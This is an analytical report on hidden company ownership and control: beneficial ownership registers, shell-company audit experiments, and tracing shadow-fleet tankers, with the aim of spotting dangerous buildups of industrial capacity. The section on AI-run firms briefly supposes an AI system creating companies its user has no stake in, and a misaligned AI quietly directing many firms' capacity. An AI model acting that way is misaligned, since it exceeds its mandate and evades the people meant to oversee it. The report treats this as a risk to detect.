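# Ownership opacity and control of productive capacity in AI-run firms

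## Owning a company, directing it, and why the difference matters for warning

Ownership opacity means that a company's records do not show who really owns it or who decides what it does. Tax authorities and police have studied it most, because criminals hide money behind companies, but it also matters to anyone watching for a dangerous military or industrial buildup. In market economies, companies hold most factories, lorry fleets, power plants and data centres. Productive capacity is what these assets could produce or move in a given time. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous purposes. Satellite photographs and production statistics can give a fair idea of how much capacity exists, but they reveal little about who directs a plant. With AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision,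 a firm may have human owners but no human making its ordinary decisions.

### What a company is in law

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, list five features that business companies share across jurisdictions: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management delegated to a board, and ownership by investors.

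A company that makes electric motors for small drones, for example, owns the winding machines, employs the staff and owes money to the copper supplier. Its shareholders do none of these things. They cannot withdraw their portion of the machinery at will, and their personal creditors cannot seize it. Limited liability protects the shareholders in turn, so an unpaid copper supplier can claim against the company's assets but not against a shareholder's house.

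Because the company is the party to every contract, a change of owner can leave almost no trace in its daily business. Most contracts cannot be transferred without the other side's consent, but Armour and colleagues explain that a sale of the company's shares moves all of them together, and only counterparties who negotiated that right in advance can object. The motor factory could have a new owner within days and keep its name, staff and suppliers. Companies can also own other companies, each with its own pool of assets. Businesses mostly do this for ordinary reasons, such as letting lenders judge one line of business at a time, but the arrangement can make it harder to see where a group's assets are.

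Shareholders provide capital, elect the board and receive any dividends. The board of directors has the power to run the company and appoints managers to make daily decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Every American state has an equivalent rule, according to a law-school text on Open Casebook. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. At the motor factory, then, shareholders might vote on a merger, the board would decide whether to enter the military market, and a manager would decide whose order goes first on the winding line. A shareholder who dislikes a customer cannot cancel that customer's order, and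 although a majority of shareholders has the strong power to replace the directors, using it is slow.

Scholars disagree about whether shareholders own the company. Some hold that shareholders own only their shares, because no one can own a legal person. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, defends the more familiar view that they do own the company. He defines ownership as a residual right of control (the right to decide whatever contracts leave open) together with a claim to some of the residual income. This dispute matters less for warning than one might expect, because Langlois is writing about legal right and grants that managers have a great deal of control in practice.

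### Title, profit and direction

Who legally owns the motor factory, who profits from it, and who decides what it makes and for whom are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In a workshop whose owner works at the bench, the answer to all three is the same person.

Now suppose that the company's shares are registered to a law firm's service company, which holds them for an annual fee. Under a private agreement, the dividends go to a retired engineer abroad who paid for the machines. The engineer leaves production decisions to a trading house that lent the working capital, and the loan agreement lets the trading house choose the general manager and approve every large order. If the trading house switches production from motors for crop-spraying drones to motors for attack drones, the shareholder list will stay the same, and the dividends may too.

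The legal owner is the person or company recorded as holding title to an asset or to shares in a firm. Here that is the service company, although the motor company is the legal owner of the machines. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names are on the papers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, treats the two as separate concepts, and only a human being can be a beneficial owner under its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023). Because either owning or controlling the company is enough, both the engineer and whoever is behind the trading house could qualify. Correctly identifying the beneficial owner may therefore not show who picks the customers.

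In practice, many rules start from shareholdings. Countries may set a threshold of up to 25 per cent, above which a shareholder counts as a beneficial owner. FATF points out that just six shareholders can divide a company so that none of them exceeds a 20 per cent threshold. It therefore asks countries to look also for control by other means, such as shares with extra votes, a power to appoint most of the senior management, the terms of a loan, or family ties. It concedes that informal control is harder to detect. Knobel calls the habit of starting from shares an "ownership bias" in *Beneficial ownership definitions*.

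A controller is whoever can in practice decide what a firm or asset is used for, whether or not they own it. British company law uses a similar idea. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) says that the ability to direct a company's activities indicates control, even if the person seeks no economic benefit. This is useful for warning because somebody who wants the motors and does not care about the money still counts. A founder who has sold most of the shares may also count if the other shareholders almost always follow their voting advice, as may an outsider who regularly directs a large part of the board. Suppliers, customers and lenders normally do not count unless the relationship differs materially from the usual kind. The trading house probably does count, because ordinary lenders do not choose the general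 manager. A controller also need not be human. Another company, a ministry or, at least in principle, an AI system could be one, though none of these could be a beneficial owner.

At the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, one party owns the shares, another votes nearly all of them, and a third has the last word on the board. The owner is Yuching Holding, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech. In October 2025, after individual board members asked for an inquiry, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and transferred all the shares but one to a trustee. It kept these measures in place when it ordered a full investigation in February 2026. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", and the transfer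 took away only its majority of votes.

In China the separation ran the other way. Nexperia (2026) stated in August that its Chinese entities had operated outside its governance since October 2025 and that it had no control over them. The court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls these subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). According to the head of Nexperia's Chinese business, about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan before the dispute (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). An inventory of that plant's machines would presumably have shown little change between September and November 2025, although by November the headquarters in Nijmegen could no longer direct its Chinese operations.

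The Dutch government had intervened separately over how Nexperia was directed. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952, to keep Nexperia's production available to Europe in an emergency. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives as grounds the improper transfer of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, which it attributes to the suspended chief executive. The minister suspended the order in November 2025 after talks with China, but the court case continued. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million in total. Evertiq reports that Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Although everyone in this dispute is named and represented by lawyers, who controls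 Nexperia still depends on which plant is meant.

### Shells, fronts and nominees

Other owners and controllers avoid being named. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, often used to hold assets or pass on money. It may be lawful and idle, with only a bank account. A shelf company is a similar entity that someone registers and leaves dormant, often to sell later to a buyer who wants a company with some history.

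A front company does real or apparent business to hide for whom or for what it acts. A shell might hold the shares of the motor factory, and an inspector who visits it may find just a letterbox. A front might be a hobby shop that sells drones to the public and secretly passes every third crate of motors to an army. An inspector may find staff, stock and customers there. Inspecting the premises can't establish that the shop is a front, because only its hidden purpose makes it one.

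*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (FATF and Egmont Group, 2018) draws on 106 case studies. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, and front companies appeared less often. That pattern may not hold for industrial capacity, because the cases concern hidden wealth, and money can pass through a company that exists only on paper. Someone who wants motors needs a firm that can take delivery of copper and ship goods, which favours front companies, or real factories under hidden direction.

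A nominee is a person or firm that lends its name as owner or director and follows someone else's instructions, as the law firm's service company does in the example. Nominees are lawful in most countries and often harmless. They routinely obey, whereas an ordinary representative, such as a director whom a large shareholder puts on the board, exercises independent judgment. In the worst cases, nominees know nothing about the business. FATF notes that in some documented cases nominees signed undated resignation letters in advance, so that the real owner could dismiss them at any moment and even backdate the dismissal. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, whether the agent is a human nominee or an AI system.

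### Firms run by AI agents

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI agents make the ordinary business decisions. Early examples already exist. The definition does not specify who owns the firm or receives its profits, and it does not fully settle who controls it. The owners of the motor factory might let an AI agent choose suppliers, set prices and accept orders. They still control the factory if they can overrule the agent and do so when they disagree. It is less clear who controls it if they cannot understand the agent's decisions or do not dare to interrupt them.

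The firm most similar to an AI-run firm is one that only automates fixed instructions. Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, gives the example of a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The human who set the prices controls that business. The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) contrasts this with a firm where an AI system decides with substantial autonomy and in ways that even its developers cannot always predict. In such a firm, a founder without technical knowledge who only pays for the service might own the company without controlling it. In a more extreme case, someone asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to set up companies in which that person has no stake.

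Existing rules handle this awkwardly. When nobody can identify a beneficial owner, FATF falls back on recording the senior managing official, who in an AI-run firm could manage very little. Knobel would widen the definition to include any human who benefits from the company, above all financially. This would probably help with unpaid tax and unpaid damages, but it seems less useful for finding out what a factory is for. Following the motor factory's dividends leads to the retired engineer, who doesn't know who is buying the motors.

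### The concern and the question

In ACAMS Today, a trade magazine for specialists in financial crime, Knobel warns that AI agents could create hundreds of companies (*AI, human accountability and company ownership*, 2025). Knobel worries about crime that no penalty deters and debts for which no human is liable. A related concern is that a human group, or a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), could direct much civilian industrial capacity through many ordinary-looking firms. Outsiders could see the firms' total capacity without realizing that a single group or AI directs it.

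Suppose twenty workshops each make 3,000 drone motors a month, which together is enough for 15,000 four-rotor drones. If the workshops are rivals serving farmers, film crews and hobbyists, they are a healthy small industry. But if all twenty follow one controller's decisions, which is called common direction, the controller could divert the whole supply to a single purpose, perhaps within weeks. The measured capacity is the same in both cases. None of the firms need be large enough to attract attention, and each might pass an inspection honestly, with staff who believe they work for an independent business.

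Warning time is the interval between the first reliable sign of a threat and the moment it can be carried out. Defenders can try to lengthen it by measuring capacity, that is, by counting plants, machines, vehicles, chips and megawatts and watching for growth that civilian demand does not explain. They can also try to attribute control, which means establishing, with stated confidence, who controls a firm or asset. Both take analysts, money and legal powers, and no government has enough of these to do both fully. The question is whether the same extra effort would add more warning time if it went to attributing control than if it went to measuring capacity.

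## Shell companies and registers of beneficial owners

Governments already require companies, or the agents who set them up, to record a human owner, and many collect these records in a central register. They designed this system to combat money laundering, but an analyst who wants to know who directs a motor factory would probably start with it too. How much the analyst learns depends on how easily people can conceal their connection to the factory and whether anyone checks what they report.

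### Layers, nominees and trusts

Suppose a buyer wants to own the motor factory without appearing in its records. The buyer forms company A, A forms company B, and B buys the factory. The factory's shareholder list names only B, so an investigator has to find out who owns B and then who owns A. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that setting up a shell company like A or B often takes only hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

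Tracing a company's ownership through another company is hard, especially if the two are in different countries. Police powers largely stop at the border, so the investigator may need help from a foreign authority at each step. That authority can do little if nobody collected the owner's identity. As one company-formation agent told Findley and colleagues, "no information is taken, so none can be given." In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean arms bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but there was no information on who controlled the company.

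Large schemes can involve many companies. *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study by van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues (2011), describes a bribery case in which the carmaker Daimler made payments meant for Russian officials. The case involved 27 companies with registrations or addresses in seven jurisdictions, including Britain, Ireland, the United States, the Bahamas and the Seychelles.

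The buyer can also put a nominee at any layer. Some nominees are professionals, and Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* studies them partly through the marketing material of firms that sell shell companies. Others are relatives or close associates who act under an informal agreement, as the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) warns in *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*. If the buyer's cousin holds the shares in A, A's shareholder list is accurate, but there may be no document connecting A to the buyer.

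A trust splits ownership differently. Someone hands assets to a trustee, who holds them for the benefit of other people. If a trust holds the shares in A, the trustee has legal title, the beneficiaries will receive the money, and the person who set up the trust may have kept the power to replace the trustee. Any of them might control A. The trustee can itself be a company, which adds another layer. American states require only certain types of trust to register, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

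### How a 13 per cent share can carry full control

The buyer does not have to pay for the whole factory either. Suppose its shares are worth €10 million, each share carries one vote, and none of the companies has debts. B buys 51 per cent of the factory for €5.1 million. A supplies 51 per cent of B's money, about €2.6 million, in return for 51 per cent of B's shares. The buyer supplies 51 per cent of A's money, about €1.33 million, on the same terms, and passive investors provide the rest. The buyer's economic share of the factory is then

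0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.133,

or 13.3 per cent. If the factory pays out €100 in dividends and the companies above it pass everything on, the buyer receives about €13.

The buyer controls a majority of the votes at every level, even though the other investors together supplied almost 87 per cent of the money. With 51 per cent of the votes in A, the buyer can elect A's board. A's board casts the majority vote in B and so chooses B's board, which chooses the factory's board. This gives the buyer full control of ordinary business, such as which customers to supply. A few decisions may need a larger majority. In Britain, for example, changing a company's articles (its internal rules) takes 75 per cent of the votes.

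With two tiers, the buyer's economic share would be 26 per cent, just above the usual 25 per cent disclosure threshold, and the third tier takes it well below. The threshold is a convention with some reasons behind it, though they don't have much to do with who chooses the company's customers. It keeps the list of owners short, because no more than three people can each hold over a quarter of a company. In Britain, anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can also block a decision that needs 75 per cent.

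An official who only multiplies the percentages will therefore miss the buyer. British law instead treats somebody with a majority stake in A, which has a majority stake in B, as holding all of B's shares in the factory, so the buyer is well over the threshold. If A and B are British companies that report their own owners, the factory's entry will name only B, and a reader has to check B's entry and then A's to find the buyer.

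Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is anyone who either owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the ownership interests or exercises "substantial control". The buyer would meet the second test whatever share the multiplication gives. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, which applies from July 2027, multiplies shares down the chain but also has a separate test for control.

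Share tests also miss anyone who controls a firm without owning shares, as the trading house does through its loan agreement. A broad control test covers such cases in principle, but someone has to recognise the arrangement and report it honestly.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

When Findley and colleagues published *Global Shell Games* in 2012, they knew of only one government register, in Jersey, that held beneficial owners' names. Asking who owned a company was mostly left to corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for customers. FATF's rules required providers to identify those customers, but nobody knew how many complied.

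The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. In the typical email, the consultant said he wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what this would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

They then varied the details at random, as in a drug trial. In the control version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited FATF's rules, mentioned penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

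A reply counted as fully compliant if the provider asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document. In 48 per cent of replies the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent the provider did not ask for any documents.

The non-reply rate among providers was 49 per cent in the international sample and 77 per cent in a separate American one. If silence was a way of turning away suspicious customers, the system worked better than the replies suggest, but most of the silent firms were probably not screening for risk. When the researchers wrote to them under another name and asked only whether they were still in business and taking customers, more than 90 per cent ignored that email as well.

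Contrary to expectation, providers in tax havens were the least likely to offer a company with no identity check. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 providers there before receiving such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made one. In the American sample, 41.5 per cent of providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* reports that in 2012 a firm in Belize checked a radio journalist's identity and a firm in Delaware did not.

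Whether poorer countries do well depends on the measure. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 providers and counted as failing any that offered a company without certified photo identification, including those that accepted a plain passport scan. By that standard, 55.6 per cent of the providers who replied in developing countries failed, compared with 51.2 per cent in rich countries and 35.5 per cent in tax havens, which do best on both measures.

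Providers also paid little attention to risk. They made anonymous offers to the corruption profile about as often as to the control, and fewer asked it for certified documents (15.2 against 18.9 per cent). The terrorism profile needed 18.5 approaches to get an anonymous offer, against 11.5 for the control, partly because more providers did not reply. Citing FATF's rules made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority reduced anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails.

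Findley and colleagues also conclude that customers can bribe a significant proportion of providers to break the rules, which seems too strong. Offering extra money did cut requests for certified documents to 14.2 per cent, but offers of anonymous companies fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

The researchers broke off contact before buying anything. This probably matters little, because Sharman had earlier followed 45 providers to the last step and none changed its requirements. The bigger limitation for attributing control is that the study counts obtaining a certified passport copy as success, and the copy only proves who the customer is. If the customer is a nominee, a fully compliant provider will have the nominee's passport on file instead of that of the person in control.

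A second round in 2020–21 used about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two.

| Outcome, as a share of emails sent | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

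A customer now needed about 10 approaches to find an anonymous company, down from 11, even though governments had tightened their laws over the decade. Findley and colleagues say that the problem may have got worse, but they call their conclusions tentative because the pool of providers had changed. Refusals also rose, and a refusal stops the customer from getting a company, as an identity check does. The safest reading is that there was no clear improvement.

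Banks offer a second chance to identify an owner, since a shell company is of little use without a bank account. In a related experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed 12 real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for accounts. *Banking bad?* (2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between risky and harmless customers. The amount of money a customer would bring made just as little difference, which suggests that the banks were following routine instead of weighing risk against reward. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that they had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers would have been enough.

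### What registers record and who may see them

A register of beneficial owners typically lists each owner's name, date of birth, nationality and country of residence, and how they own or control the company. The company usually supplies this information itself. Since FATF tightened its standard in 2022, countries have had to make companies keep the information and also place it with a public body, through a register or an equally efficient mechanism. The information must be adequate, accurate and up to date, and the authorities must be able to get it quickly. FATF does not require countries to make it public.

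Britain has made its register of beneficial owners public since 2016. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted entries without proof. Findley and colleagues mention entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the registrar can now question and reject filings. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and beneficial owners have also had to verify their identity, and the government planned a transition of about a year for existing ones. These checks should remove invented names, but they will do less about nominees, who are real people with genuine passports.

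The EU has moved away from public access. A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in a case against Luxembourg's business register. It held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, beyond what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, closed their registers to the public within days.

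The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package gives access to registers of beneficial owners to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering and related crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into national law. The package also gives registrars the power to check entries and inspect company premises, and from July 2027 nominees will have to disclose whom they act for.

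The authorities kept their access throughout, so a government analyst looking for a buildup has probably lost little. An outside researcher has lost more, because searching thousands of companies for a recurring name is much harder if each request needs a justification, and an interest in industrial capacity may not count as one.

In the United States, the government is losing information about who owns companies. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, companies began reporting their owners in 2024 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The register was meant for law enforcement and national security agencies, with some access for banks, and was never public. FinCEN's original rule covered 32,556,929 companies, according to GAO. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted every company formed in the United States and every American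 owner. That left about 20,000 companies expected to report in the first year, or roughly one in 1,600 of those originally covered.

The exemption for American companies applies regardless of the owner's nationality. Foreigners can generally form a company in the United States without restriction, so a foreign controller who does so has nothing to report, while one who registers an existing foreign company to do business there must report. State records fill little of this gap, because most states collect the names of directors or officers but most do not collect those of shareholders.

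GAO recommended in May 2026 that the Treasury identify ways to address the resulting risks, but the Treasury disagreed. On 11 August it announced a final rule that makes the exemptions permanent, and said it would delete the information Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). The rule took effect three days later.

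Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion breaks federal record-keeping rules. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues, but it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). The exemptions remain in force for now.

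Even the original American reporting rule would have missed much productive capacity. It exempted public utilities, which include many power companies, and any company with more than 20 full-time employees, over $5 million in annual receipts and an office in the country. FinCEN considered such companies less likely to launder money. A motor factory with 60 workers would probably never have had to report, while a highly automated factory with five employees would have had to report until March 2025.

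### Whether registers work

The evidence that stricter laws change behaviour is fairly weak. Findley and colleagues scored countries' laws as they stood in 2010 and compared the scores with how well local providers had complied. Providers in countries with stricter laws complied better, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Allred and colleagues used FATF's own grades for rules on company ownership and found that they explained less than 4 per cent. FATF's executive secretary said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise.

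However, several countries that regulate service providers had near-perfect records in the first round of the experiment, which suggests that identity checks can work when someone supervises the providers. The experiments also provide little evidence about registers themselves, because the researchers scored whether providers asked for documents. A new government register that collects names without documents would not have changed the results. Findley and colleagues leave open whether this is a weakness of their experiment or of the registers.

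Even an unverified register can help investigators find companies under common control. If one person owns twenty motor workshops and reports this truthfully, a search by name will show it in minutes. If the entry is false, it gives investigators someone to question and, in many countries, an offence to charge. But a controller who is preparing something dangerous has a strong reason to use a different nominee for each workshop. A register is therefore best at ruling out honest companies, which is useful if it leaves analysts fewer to examine.

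The main objection in the United States is cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the final rule a victory for small businesses and said it removes a burden from millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. The burden on each company was modest, since FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. But the total is large across 32 million companies, nearly all of them harmless.

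Findley and colleagues have argued that enforcing the rules can't be very expensive, because poor countries do it better than rich ones. This is not a strong reply, because it concerns government spending rather than company spending, and because poor countries do better only on the narrower of the two measures. A better reply is that a country could keep the duty to report but limit it to riskier companies. GAO similarly asks the Treasury to address the risk of shell companies while keeping the burden on legitimate businesses low.

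Privacy is a stronger objection to making registers public than to keeping registers at all. Publishing an owner's name and holdings can expose the person to fraud, harassment or worse, and most owners have done nothing to justify that risk. Limiting access to the authorities and to people with a good reason removes much of the danger. But it also shuts out many readers who might notice a false entry, which matters because registrars have often checked so little themselves.

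Both sides take for granted that every chain of companies ends in a person who gives the orders. American law, like FATF's standard, accepts only a human being as a beneficial owner, and a service provider's check is largely a look at a passport. If the name in the register is wrong, both sides assume that somebody is hiding behind it and that a more determined investigator could find them. This is reasonable for almost every company that exists today, but if no human directs a company, the register could be complete and accurate and still name a person who gives no orders.

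## Who directs a ship, a factory or a power plant

Company registers at best list the people behind a company, and the company that holds title to a ship or plant may have little control over how it is used. Merchant ships are the clearest case, because several firms in different countries can each have legal authority over part of one ship's operations.

### Who can give a ship orders

A ship's registered owner, the company that holds title to it, is often a shell company that has no other assets and holds the ship for a beneficial owner. The laws of the flag state, the country that registers the ship, apply on board. Kaca and Pastucha explain in *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (2026) that a ship may have only one flag and that the flag state has to enforce shipping rules on it.

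Many registered owners do not run their ships. They hire a technical manager to supply the crew and keep the ship safe and in repair, and often a commercial manager to find it work. They can also charter the ship out. A bareboat charterer takes the ship without a crew, sometimes for years, and runs it almost as an owner would. A time charterer takes the ship with its crew for a fixed period and chooses the voyages. On a tanker, the oil may belong to yet another party.

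| Party | What it can order |
|---|---|
| Registered owner | Sale, mortgage or charter of the ship, and its choice of managers and flag; little say over voyages while a charter runs |
| Beneficial owner | Nothing directly, but can usually instruct the registered owner's directors |
| Flag state | Inspections and repairs; can strike the ship off its register, but does not normally choose voyages or cargoes |
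| Technical manager | Crewing, maintenance and safety; can keep the ship in port for repairs |
| Bareboat charterer | Nearly everything except sale or mortgage, including the choice of master and crew |
| Time charterer | Destinations and cargoes within the limits of the contract, but not who commands the ship |
| Cargo owner | Where its own cargo goes, usually through the charterer |

Who counts as a ship's controller therefore depends on what the ship is used for. A time charter is enough for someone who wants to move oil for six months. But Kaca and Pastucha report that tankers carrying Russian oil are also used to sabotage undersea cables. A time charter gives no right to order sabotage, and a master may refuse any order that endangers the ship, so in such a case it matters more who picks and pays the master.

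Shipping databases cover only some of these roles. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) lists the tanker *Amulet* with an Omani flag, a registered owner in the United Arab Emirates, and two managers there, one of them responsible for safety. The entry has no column for a charterer or a human owner.

### Counting the shadow fleet

*Amulet* belongs to the shadow fleet, a large group of mostly old tankers that carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela outside Western insurance and oversight. The fleet grew quickly after the G7 countries and their allies restricted Russian oil in 2022. Under their price cap, Western firms may insure or ship the oil only if it sells below a set price.

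Recent estimates of the shadow fleet's size range from 176 to 1,423 tankers, mainly because they count different things. The lowest figure comes from Hilgenstock and colleagues at the KSE Institute in Kyiv and covers a single month. They found that 325 tankers carried Russian oil in June 2026, and that 176 of these had no owner, manager or flag in the G7 coalition and no insurance from the main international group of insurers. KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) lists 862 shadow vessels that have carried Russian oil since the start of 2023. Kaca and Pastucha put Russia's current fleet at about 700.

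Other estimates also include the ships that serve Iran and Venezuela. Lin (2025), in *Shadow fleet expands to maintain sanctioned oil flows*, reports that the data company S&P Global counted 978 tankers, with about 18.5 per cent of the world's tanker capacity. Vesseltracker (2025) gives the highest figure, 1,423.

Once analysts settle on a definition, they can usually name the individual ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, oversees a scheme that gives each ship a number that stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag. According to IMO, its public database holds more than 200,000 active ships and 300,000 companies. In Hilgenstock and colleagues' tracker, tanker 9348479 appears in one list as *Lucky Fairy*, flagged in Cameroon, and in another as *Tiral*, flagged in Sierra Leone. Without the number, a reader would probably take them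 for two ships.

Following the ships at sea is harder. Crews routinely switch off or falsify the signal that broadcasts a ship's position, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. Vesseltracker mentions 46 cases of ships using the identification numbers of scrapped vessels. Hilgenstock and colleagues could not establish a destination for 40 per cent of the oil that shadow tankers carried in June 2026. But a tanker carrying Russian oil usually has to load at a Russian port, where it is difficult to hide. The same researchers therefore know that 431 of the 596 tankers under EU sanctions have loaded there again since the EU listed them. Between August 2024 and June 2026 those ships moved 1.03 billion barrels, about a quarter of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

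### How many have no known owner

There is no agreed figure for the share of shadow tankers with unknown owners. Brookings' *Where did Russia’s shadow fleet come from?* defines the fleet as ships without a clear beneficial owner, which makes the share 100 per cent. Ships that meet this definition made up about 35 per cent of tanker traffic from Russian ports around the start of 2025, up from roughly 6 per cent before the invasion of Ukraine.

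S&P Global's *Maritime shadow fleet* (2025) divides an earlier count of 940 tankers into 520 with links to sanctions and 420 with either opaque ownership or past ties to Russia, Iran or Venezuela. The second group includes some ships with known owners and surely leaves out some sanctions-linked ships with unknown owners. An S&P audit of all the world's cargo ships above 27,000 deadweight tons found no known beneficial owner for 11 per cent, according to (Re)in Asia's *IUMI 2025* (2025).

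According to the same article, 81 per cent of the companies registered as fleet owners since 2022 are newly established, and 94 per cent of these own just one ship. One-ship companies are an old and lawful way to keep the debts of one ship from falling on the others, but they also make an owner easy to discard. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) describes how the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. The cleanup may cost $200–500 million, but there was nobody to bill, because the registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud, and no insurer came forward.

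### Changing flags

Operators also change flags, often soon after sanctions. Vesseltracker reports that 80 per cent of the ships sanctioned in 2025 had changed flag by December, after an average of 64 days, down from 267 days in 2018. Some operators invent a registration. The IMO now lists 587 ships under false flags, up from 529 in April, and warns of fake registries with their own websites and forged papers (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

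A false flag is risky, however, because a ship without a valid registration is stateless, and the law of the sea lets warships board a ship they reasonably suspect of being stateless. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on that suspicion and confirmed that it was stateless.

This pressure has led many tankers to register openly with Russia. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that 107 tankers have moved to the Russian flag since January 2025. KSE Institute (2026) says this is likely because diplomats persuaded other countries to strike sanctioned ships off their registers and navies began to stop ships without valid flags. Of the tankers now under the Russian flag, 22 per cent had earlier used a false one. The number of shadow vessels under false flags has fallen from 120 to 48, according to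 FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). The IMO's total has risen over a similar period, but it also includes ships unconnected to Russian oil.

A Russian flag shows which state protects the ship, but not who owns it or who profits from it. That is still more than the false flag revealed, and Western governments got this information by penalizing concealment, without having to trace any shell companies.

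### Tracing the people behind the tankers

When investigators do trace controllers, they usually start with something that several ships share, such as a manager or directors. In Hilgenstock and colleagues' data, five of the twenty EU-sanctioned tankers that have carried the most Russian oil since their listing each have a different registered owner but share one manager, the Russian company South Fleet Ltd. The sanctions-research firm Kharon found that after the EU sanctioned the tankers *Cortex* and *Oasis*, the shipping company Beks Gemi transferred their operations to two Panamanian companies. Both companies had the same Turkish directors, and one had almost the same name as a Hong Kong company that had once been in both ships' ownership chains.

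Boling, Choy and Garcia (2025) investigated the control of oil tankers for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. *Oil & Water* combines ship-ownership databases, company and flag records, satellite images, position signals and leaked data. It concludes that a single network based in China appeared to control at least 56 supertankers, which had moved more than 400 million barrels of sanctioned oil since 2019. Some of the evidence was financial. The network had used its ships as collateral for over $750 million in mortgages from three companies in the British Virgin Islands, all run by the same three Swiss directors.

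By May 2025 the US Treasury had sanctioned 43 of the 56 ships, but nobody had publicly identified the network behind them. The network bought its first ships in 2019 and had at least 25 by early 2022, when Western sanctions on Russia created new work for them. Outside researchers therefore took about six years to show that the ships were part of one network, though intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

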